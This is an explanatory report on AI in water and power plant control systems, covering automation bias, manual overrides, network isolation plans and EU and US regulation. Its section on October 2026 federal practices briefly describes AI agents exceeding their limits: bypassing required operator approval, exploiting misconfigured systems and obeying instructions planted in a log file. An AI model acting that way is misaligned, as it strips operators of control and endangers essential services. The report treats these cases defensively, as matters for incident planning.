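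People still help detect incidents. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, reports that human operators noticed 20% of the incidents in a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, while dedicated detection platforms found 38%.

### Whether explanations help

Having an AI explain its advice may not help staff catch its mistakes, although vendors often suggest it for that purpose. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 American clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Deliberately biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also showed which parts of an X-ray had influenced it, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the gap between the two falls was small enough to be chance. Some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do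 with the illness, but the clinicians mostly did not treat this as a warning.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had better results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check, but did little when checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze.

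These findings are compatible. An explanation helps if it points to something the person can verify. An operator at the waterworks can't check "the level sensor contributed 43% to the anomaly score", but can check "the level sensor reads 2.6 metres but the wall gauge should read 3.1" by glancing at the gauge. Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti's review of 35 studies, *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* (2025), found that technical or misleading explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff, which is a concern for small utilities.

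### Losing the skill to take over

An operator who catches the AI's error still has to do the AI's job. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. The doctors were experienced, which makes the drop more worrying. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

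Plant operators may lose skills faster than doctors because they practise less. A doctor performs colonoscopies every week, with or without AI, while an operator whose AI sets the pump schedule may not set one by hand for years, and new staff may never learn how. Many plants already rely on a few experienced people. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk, and only 5% reported no such dependence.

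### What a usable override needs

To override the AI, an operator needs the authority to do so as well as a button on a screen. If an operator has to phone a manager before taking a tank away from the AI, the time budget has to include the call, which could easily use up the tall tank's spare minute. Management also has to accept that some overrides will be wrong. An operator who expects blame for a needless override but none for following the AI will tend to follow the AI. Rob Demain of the security company e2e-assure warns in Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* that AI recommendations could come to override manual checks. A written rule about who makes the final decision guards against this.

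The operator also needs instruments that the AI cannot influence. If the AI filters the readings on the screen, or if the AI and the screen depend on the same sensor, the operator may not notice a fault. A mechanical gauge on the tank avoids this problem, but someone has to be there to read it. A camera pointed at the gauge is a cheap compromise, as long as its link does not share the AI's network.

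Operators' manual commands must not pass through the AI either. Many pumps already have a switch on the cabinet with positions for "hand", "off" and "automatic". In "hand", a wire connects the switch to the pump's starter and no software is involved. A stop button on the AI's screen is much less reliable, because it works only if the AI's server is running and nobody has tampered with it.

A separate path also has to work under the conditions in which people will need it. In March 2019, a false sensor reading led flight software on an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX, which was conventional automation rather than AI, to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots tried the manual override. They switched off the motor the software was using and tried to turn the trim wheel by hand, but at that speed the force of the air made it too hard to move. They switched the motor back on, the software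 pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. A waterworks needs to have someone try turning a large valve against full pressure to find out whether one person can do it.

Overrides need protection against misuse, because an intruder could use one to disable a defence. A sensible rule would let any operator on duty return the tank to the PLC's old program, but require a key and a second person to hand control back to the AI or bypass a safety limit. Every use of an override should set off an alarm in the control room. On a power grid, even returning to the old program needs more care, because switching off a fast controller can upset the balance between supply and demand.

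Finally, staff need to practise moving the switch from "automatic" to "hand" on a quiet day, which tests both their speed and the "hand" circuit. Staff who have never done this will be slow to do it at night during an attack, and they may not notice that the circuit failed years ago.

### Gartner's forecast

The best-known recent call for such overrides comes from Gartner, a consultancy. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that a misconfigured AI system will cause a shutdown of critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The announcement gives no probability, method or past case to support this forecast, and Gartner sells advice on the risk.

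Gartner analyst Wam Voster expects the cause to be a well-meaning engineer, a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal point rather than an attacker. That is plausible, since one misread code shut down Britain's flight-planning system. Gartner's example is a power grid whose predictive model mistakes demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. Gartner says modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time. CISA and its partners describe more limited uses, in which direct control by AI looks rare.

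Gartner wants every such system to have a "kill-switch" or other override that only authorised operators can use. In Gartner's own example, the override would probably come too late to prevent the first blackout, because automatic load shedding takes seconds or less. A person could still stop the model from repeating its mistake and begin restoring power. Two of Gartner's other recommendations would do more to prevent that first blackout: testing configuration changes on a full simulation of the system before using them, and being able to roll changes back. The term "kill-switch" also doesn't specify what is shut off, and at a waterworks it has to stop the AI while leaving the pumps running.

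### Isolation under CI Fortify

Isolation goes further than overriding the AI on one system, because it disconnects the whole plant from outside networks and any AI running on them. A utility needs to be able to run its OT in isolation so that it can keep delivering its service instead of shutting down. In 2021, for example, the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline shut down its 8,850-kilometre pipeline as a precaution after an intrusion into its office network. The Australian Signals Directorate lists a week of fuel shortages on the US East Coast among the results.

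The July 2026 guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sets out six steps:

1. Identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the vital service.
2. Identify critical customers, such as hospitals or military bases, and set a target for what they must receive.
3. Group systems by how critical and how exposed they are.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems and find the places to cut.
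5. Build the separation, so that vital systems share no active equipment with the rest.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

The second step makes the others easier. A waterworks that normally supplies 20 litres per second might find that it needs only 12 to supply the hospital and meet households' minimum needs. It can then leave some pumps, and the software that schedules them, out of the vital set.

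The fifth step is usually the most expensive, because plant operators tend to rely on office services without realizing it. The guide's examples include shared storage, backups, login systems and the servers that translate computer names into network addresses. If a SCADA screen checks passwords against an office server, it may work for hours after the cut, but the next shift won't be able to log in.

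For the last step, the agencies recommend a graduated plan and tell operators to choose the trigger for each stage in advance. They illustrate the plan with a fictitious electricity transmission company, and the table gives examples of triggers such a company might choose.

| Stage | What the company disconnects | Illustrative trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to OT for people working remotely | A national warning about attacks on the sector |
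| 2 | Remote access to OT from the company's own premises | An attack on a utility with the same equipment |
| 3 | All links between OT and other networks | An intruder in the office network |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to the OT of other companies | A neighbouring company reports an intruder in its OT |
| 5 | Everything that remains | Signs of tampering with the company's own controllers |

Stage 1 causes little disruption, so the company can use it on weak evidence. Stage 5 may cut the link to the organisation that schedules power across the grid, so the company's staff would have to coordinate with it by phone. If the company sets triggers in advance, tired staff don't have to argue about how much disruption to accept during an attack, and an automated responder has a clear limit. The company might let software carry out stage 1 alone and have a person approve the other stages.

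The agencies advise testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a test of one system may miss something it needs from another. They also advise keeping a paper copy of the plan, which staff can still read if the intruder has locked the computers. Once the systems are isolated, a well-meaning contractor can quickly reconnect them by plugging in a modem, so staff have to keep checking the isolation, for example by testing whether a computer on one side can reach the other.

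Australia's original CI Fortify guidance sets operators the goal of maintaining critical services while isolated for three months. The July guide, backed by more countries, recommends only that operators consider how they would run for an extended period.

### How long plants can run by hand

In November, SANS (2026) presented its ninth annual State of ICS/OT Security Survey, for which it asked 696 people whether their critical operations could run in manual mode, without the central control system, for more than 48 hours. Of these, 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially and 40% did not know. The finding is often quoted, including in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report published on 17 November by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group. The report calls for resilience to become a central aim of American AI security policy.

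The 40% may partly reflect who answered the survey. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, while Hinton calls them industrial security professionals. Hinton's description better matches the previous edition, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), which lists security analysts, managers and architects as the most common roles. A security analyst may not know what the pump operators can do, though that is itself a gap. Seven vendors sponsored the 2026 survey, and several of them sell monitoring tools for industrial networks.

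Manual operation is also harder than isolation. An isolated waterworks keeps its PLCs and SCADA screens, and staff take over only the tasks that relied on the cut connections, such as sending readings to the billing system. The 15% figure therefore understates how many plants could run in isolation. It applies when an intruder is already inside and staff can no longer trust the controllers.

The town's tank shows why so few plants are confident. The water level rises 10 millimetres a minute when the inlet valve is open and falls 20 when it is closed. To keep the level between 2.6 and 3.4 metres by hand, someone has to open the valve, close it 80 minutes later and open it again 40 minutes after that, day and night. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least four full-time people for one tank. A skilled operator could leave the valve partly open instead. If inflow and outflow differ by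 only 1 litre per second, the level takes over 13 hours to cross the same range. But the town's demand changes through the day, so the operator would have to correct the setting regularly.

Senior executives seem more optimistic than practitioners. SANS asked a separate group of executives what would happen if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT. All who answered expected production to continue, 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% for a time on manual controls. This question differs from the one about 48 hours, and SANS does not say how many executives answered, so the contrast is only suggestive. Only 14% of the executives reported routine technical testing. Incident exercises are mandatory for plant managers and frontline operators, who would do the manual work, in 58% of programmes, and for office IT security staff in 83%.

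An older SANS survey, from 2023, found that 56% of organisations had documented and exercised a plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during an incident. However, the exercise may have been only a tabletop discussion, and the plan may not cover two days of reduced running. SANS recommends that engineers lead such discussions every quarter. The discussions are good for exposing unclear responsibilities, but to find out whether four people can keep a tank filled for a weekend, an operator has to have them do it for a weekend, at one site and with the PLC ready to take over again.

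Forty-eight hours may not be enough either. In the 2026 survey, 31% of ransomware incidents stopped a facility or system for 8 to 30 days, and another 11% did so for one to three months.

### Cloud AI during isolation

An AI tool that runs in the cloud stops receiving readings by stage 3 of the plan at the latest. If it advises on the pump schedule, staff have to set the schedule themselves. If it is a detector, it stops monitoring the plant when an attack is most likely. If it controls a valve, the valve stays where the last command put it, unless the PLC has a heartbeat timer and takes over. If it ordered the isolation, it can't reverse the order, so someone on site has to be able to.

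Software on the plant's own server may also fail when disconnected, because it may have to check its licence with the vendor every few days or send difficult cases to a larger model elsewhere. A one-hour test would miss both problems. The disconnection has to outlast any licence or stored login, but staff can shorten it by asking the vendor for a licence that expires during the test.

Many operators have such links to find. In the 2025 survey, only 17% of respondents reported no cloud use in either their OT or their IT networks. The Australian guide includes "private cloud" services in its mapping step, since a private cloud is still hosted at another organisation's site and reached over a network connection.

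A waterworks has three reasonable options. It can plan to do without the AI, which uses a little more electricity. It can keep a smaller model on site, though its accuracy will drift over three months without updates. Or it can leave a data diode in place so that readings still reach an analyst, who phones with advice. The agencies accept that diodes may keep some data moving during a long isolation, but warn that a badly installed one can disrupt operations by dropping replies that some equipment expects.

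Systems that a third party runs entirely are the hardest for people to take over. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) describes how a 2025 attack on Collins Aerospace, which supplies airport passenger systems, led to weeks of cancelled and delayed flights. The software was conventional rather than AI, but the airports depended on it and could neither repair nor replace it. Waterfall, which sells products for separating networks, concludes that such systems need manual fallbacks or rapid recovery. A utility that buys its AI as a service will be in the same position unless it keeps its older way of working.

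### The risks of isolation

An isolated plant stops receiving security patches, and outside specialists can no longer monitor it remotely. Staff then bring in files on USB sticks, which can also carry malicious software, and the machine that scans the sticks may be missing updates too. Each of these problems grows over the three months, so reconnecting can be riskier than staying isolated. Staff need to patch and check the systems in stages before restoring the links.

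Isolation does not remove an intruder who is already inside, and malicious code may be set to act after the system is disconnected. The Australian guidance therefore pairs isolation with the ability to rebuild vital systems completely from tested offline backups, with spare equipment close at hand. In the 2025 survey, 66% of respondents had backup, recovery or failover procedures for OT, but only a third tested or simulated recovery.

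Respondents to the later survey estimated how soon their most critical facility could recover from an attack that forced manual running or a full rebuild. Overall, 27% believed they could do it within a day, compared with 46% of those that test their plans yearly and include control systems in their continuity planning. Hinton, however, cites research by the data company Cohesity in which real recoveries took about twice as long as planned.

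A crisis that forces one utility into isolation will probably force others too, and they will compete for the same vendors, repair specialists, fuel and treatment chemicals. A contract that promises an engineer within a day is less reliable when a hundred customers hold the same contract, so a utility planning for three months of isolation needs its own stock of spare PLCs and chlorine.

Some plants cannot isolate at all. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who says that cutting off some old systems would cause serious operational problems, and that people who write such guidance often do not know what these plants look like. His criticism is reasonable for a utility with decades of undocumented links, but the agencies do allow for such cases. They advise strengthening the boundary and preparing to rebuild quickly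 where widely scattered sites or safety requirements rule out full isolation. For sites joined by a telecoms carrier's network, dedicated encryption devices can provide effective isolation while the link works, but operators still need a plan for losing it.

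## What do laws and standards require, and who is responsible?

Utilities are not legally required to follow the isolation guide or the December 2025 guidance on AI in OT. Standards such as IEC 62443 are also voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Some rules are binding, but few of them mention AI, and Europe's main rules for AI in infrastructure do not apply yet.

| Binding rule | Who has to follow it | Position in December 2026 |
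|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules for infrastructure | Vendors and users of AI safety components | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Medium-sized and large operators in essential sectors | Applies through national laws |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software | Reporting duties apply, and most others start on 11 December 2027 |
| NERC CIP standards | Companies that run the North American high-voltage grid | Applies |
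| America's Water Infrastructure Act | US water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Applies |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Users of AI that controls critical infrastructure | Applies |

Suppose a vendor sells an AI tool that detects intruders and isolates equipment. The contractor that installs it at a waterworks (the integrator) lets it change firewall rules. The tool misidentifies a technician's laptop as an intruder and isolates a pumping station. The firewall now blocks the water tower signal that the pumps depend on, so they stop and the town loses water pressure. Each company's obligations depend heavily on where this happens and, in Europe, on whether the tool counts as a safety component.

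### When infrastructure AI is high-risk in the EU

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Separate product laws cover railways and aviation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, defines a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes such as convenience or better performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

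The European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidelines on these categories in May. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the guidelines add the condition that the operator must be a "critical entity" designated by its government under a separate EU law. The same tool could therefore be high-risk in a city but not in a small town. Operators do not have to tell vendors whether they have been designated, though they can demand high-risk compliance when they buy. Until then, a vendor may not know whether a customer is a critical entity.

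The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A pressure sensor in a monitoring system, or a forecast of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | No example given |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts, or warnings of a coming outage |
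| Gas | No example given | Maintenance forecasts for a pipeline with independent safety systems |
| Road traffic | Software that adjusts traffic lights | Traffic analysis that does not change the lights |

The electricity examples are hard to tell apart, since both kinds of system find anomalies and leave the decision to staff. The Commission also excludes a forecast of grid imbalances because it sees no direct link to harm, even though it accepts that a wrong forecast could affect grid stability. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with a definition that covers dangerous failures.

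Some of the exclusions also rely on a person making the final decision. Yet under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls into a listed use. It can only help a vendor show that the system's task is minor, such as only preparing information. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption for minor tasks to help few infrastructure systems.

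The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

### The exclusion for cybersecurity tools

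A recital in the AI Act's explanatory introduction says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. If this exclusion covers the tool at the pumping station, the high-risk rules do not apply to it, even though it can stop the water.

The Commission's example of an excluded tool carries much less risk than the tool at the waterworks, which changes a firewall that the pumps depend on. The excluded tool monitors the communication networks of an electricity grid, alerts security staff and runs independently of the systems that control the grid, so a false alarm just wastes someone's time.

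*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the second part of the definition can cover systems whose purpose has nothing to do with safety. On that reading, an automated responder that can cut off a town's water is a safety component whatever its vendor calls it. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but do not let them override the articles, which supports this reading. But the EU amended the definition partly to narrow it and left the recital unchanged, so a vendor could argue that lawmakers meant to exclude security products.

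The exclusion seems to apply to a detector that only raises alarms, but it is doubtful for one that can isolate a pump. A vendor probably cannot avoid high-risk classification by selling the detector and the program that acts on its alarms as separate products, because the draft guidelines treat linked AI systems, including AI agents, as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together.

The exclusion may not extend to AI built into regulated products either. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) reports that the draft guidance treats cybersecurity AI in those products as potentially high-risk. The same software could therefore be exempt in a water network but regulated when built into a machine.

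### What the high-risk rules require

Under the act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Most duties fall on the provider.

The provider has to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state, and has to help them stay alert to automation bias. The deployer has to assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. At the waterworks, a button that halts the AI but leaves the firewall blocking the pumps would meet the safe-stop requirement poorly.

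The system must also be accurate enough for its purpose, and the provider must state its accuracy in the instructions, but the act sets no minimum. Because attacks are rare, even a detector with high stated accuracy may raise mostly false alarms, so utilities should ask how many false isolations to expect each year at their own site.

The act's cybersecurity rules require the provider to take suitable measures against attacks specific to AI, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model. Measures for robustness may include backups or failsafes.

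Vendors of infrastructure AI can check their own compliance without an outside body. They would normally do this by following harmonised standards, technical documents whose followers are presumed to have met the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, but standards on subjects such as accuracy are still in development. A vendor that wants to comply early therefore has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy will mean.

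### Dates and exemptions

The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed the rules. The rules for AI in critical infrastructure were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The amendment also moved machinery into a group of products that follow their own sector's law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by the same date.

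Systems on the market before the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of a model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one in November 2027 can still sell identical units in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which may affect city-run waterworks.

This could discourage useful updates, because a vendor that redesigns its tool to cause fewer false isolations may lose an exemption it would keep by leaving the design alone. It is also unclear whether retraining a detector on new plant data counts as a significant change, a question nearly every operator of such a detector will face.

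Providers and deployers of any AI system must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Since the July amendment, companies no longer have to ensure a particular level of knowledge.

### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

Europe's general cybersecurity laws matter more until December 2027, and after that they will still matter more for any tool outside the high-risk category. One of them, NIS2, covers sectors including energy, transport, drinking water and wastewater. It mostly applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover.

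These operators have to manage the risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers, and plan how to keep their service running. Their senior managers have to approve the measures and can be liable for failures. For the most important operators, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services, so an incident does not require an attacker. If the AI's mistake severely disrupts the water supply, the waterworks has to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later. It would probably not have to report a ten-minute interruption that nobody notices.

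The Cyber Resilience Act covers the product itself. From December 2027, manufacturers must sell products with secure default settings, list each product's software components and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, usually at least five years. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security.

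The act also classes intrusion detection and prevention systems as important products that need an outside assessment. A tool that falls outside the AI Act because it is only for cybersecurity could therefore face a stricter check under this act. But the assessors would check whether attackers can break into the tool, which is a poor guide to how often it will cut off a healthy pumping station.

A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Its vendor still has to meet the AI Act's requirements for accuracy and human oversight.

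### The United States

American rules depend much more on the sector. The strictest are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission makes them binding in the United States. In 2019 NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations.

The standards cover the high-voltage grid and generally leave out local distribution. They apply to equipment whose loss or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, whether or not it contains AI. An AI tool that can open a major breaker would clearly qualify, while a model that predicts next month's maintenance probably would not. The company that runs the grid must control changes to such equipment, restrict access to it and manage risks from suppliers. A newer standard, which companies must meet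 in stages from 2028, requires them to look for unusual activity inside their most important control networks. They may use AI for this but don't have to.

The water sector has no comparable requirements. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to automated systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. It does not require them to change a default password or put a firewall in front of a PLC. Most American water systems are too small for the act's requirements to apply.

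Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computing equipment, but it is also one of the few laws that directly address AI in infrastructure. If AI controls all or part of a critical facility, the operator must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. The operator can write this policy after the AI is running, so the requirement is a weak safeguard against a dangerous installation.

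Montana's law names NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as one such framework. This gives the framework some legal force there, though it is voluntary elsewhere. NIST has also been working on a version for critical infrastructure, which would be voluntary too.

In 2026, the White House issued an executive order on AI that concerns infrastructure security. In *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation*, Orton (2026) discusses how the order could reshape funding and security standards for essential services. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't by itself create new duties for a private utility or a town. To bind a waterworks, the order would have to rely on powers Congress has already given an agency or on conditions attached to federal money.

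### The October 2026 practices for AI agents

Federal agencies have also published advice on stopping AI agents that exceed their instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including shutting down undesired activity. For this, it recommends that organisations build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, and check that it is contained before letting it resume. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the document says they may also apply to those that deploy them.

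It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The mistake at the pumping station would probably not qualify, because the integrator had given the tool permission to isolate equipment and the tool used that permission badly. It would have qualified if the tool had needed an operator's approval and bypassed it. If the agent had followed instructions that an attacker planted in a log file, the agencies would not treat that primarily as a control incident, because the agent was doing what it was told.

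A utility can still borrow several of the practices. The agencies recommend restricting an agent's network access to an approved list, running drills, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit badly configured systems. They also give unauthorised use of physical equipment as an example of a control incident. But the advice was written for laboratories, where stopping everything is usually safe, so a utility would need to adapt it for a plant that has to keep running.

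### Who answers for the pumping station?

The table shows what each law would require of the three companies, assuming that the waterworks is large enough for the relevant law to apply and that the European rules are fully in force.

| Law | Vendor | Integrator | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if the tool is high-risk | State its accuracy, provide a safe way to stop it and correct faults | Take on the vendor's duties if it gave the tool its high-risk use | Assign trained staff, keep logs and tell the vendor about serious incidents |
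| NIS2 | Usually nothing directly | Manage its own security if it runs the tool as a service | Manage supplier risk and report a severe disruption |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Sell a secure product and keep fixing it | The same, if it substantially modifies the tool | Nothing as a user |
| US water law | Nothing | Nothing | Include the tool in its risk assessment |
| Montana's law, if the tool controls the station | Nothing | Nothing | Have a reasonable risk management policy |

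Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another AI system for a high-risk use. If a vendor sold an alarm system and an integrator connected it to the firewall, the integrator may have become the provider without realising it.

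The vendor would then have to give the integrator technical documents, access for testing and information about known failures. The vendor can avoid this duty by clearly stating, for example in a manual, that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The integrator could then have all of a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to meet them, so it should check for such a statement before accepting the job.

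Compensation is separate from compliance. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software and AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A resident can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence if a defective tool injures them or damages their home. A company that substantially modifies the tool can count as its manufacturer. The waterworks can't use this directive, and neither can a café that only lost a day's trade. Their claims depend on contracts and national law, because the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

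In the United States, liability claims mostly depend on state law. Courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, and a city's waterworks may have some legal immunity. Following a recognised standard helps a company show that it took reasonable care, though it usually isn't a complete defence.

Responsibility will therefore depend largely on the contract and the records. The contract should specify who may switch on automatic isolation, who sets the alarm threshold and who must test the link between the tower and the pumps. Otherwise, the vendor can blame the installation and the integrator can blame the product, while the town the operator serves still has no water.

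### Should OT security be mandatory?

The OT Cyber Coalition, the industry group behind November's report on resilience, also wants CISA to issue a binding directive on OT. It wants each agency to name a responsible official, list its equipment, divide its networks, control remote access and test its backups. The coalition's executive director, Tatyana Bolton, told Greig that guidance alone had not fixed the problem. CISA has issued binding directives on other subjects after voluntary measures failed.

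The directive would bind only federal civilian agencies, which use more than 8,000 buildings. Waterworks and private power companies could ignore it, although the coalition expects them to treat it as a sign of what the government considers good practice. Some of the coalition's members sell OT security products and would gain from such a rule, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong, and naming a responsible official requires few resources.

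In 2023, the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority and skipped the proper process for making rules. Two trade groups, the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association, joined the suit because they objected to the cost for small utilities and doubted that the inspectors knew enough about cybersecurity. A court suspended the requirement, and the EPA withdrew it that October.

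The American Water Works Association supports binding standards set through a body modelled on NERC, with people from the water sector writing them and the EPA approving them. This would help with expertise but not with funding. The electric grid's experience with NERC gives some reason for caution, because NERC's standards assume that equipment is on site, and companies have found it hard to use cloud-based security tools under them.

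CISA's own plans lean towards cooperation. *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a strategy to 2030 based on partnerships, guidance, investment and regional advisers. The strategy includes helping operators modernise their operational technology and detect anomalies.

Mandatory rules are easiest to justify for basic security measures. A rule against the exposed modems and default passwords behind the July 2026 attacks would be short and easy to check, and a government could pay for the work at small utilities. A ban on default passwords could have taken effect years ago. Detailed rules for AI are harder to justify at present. The EU wrote its AI requirements before the standards existed and then had to postpone the requirements.
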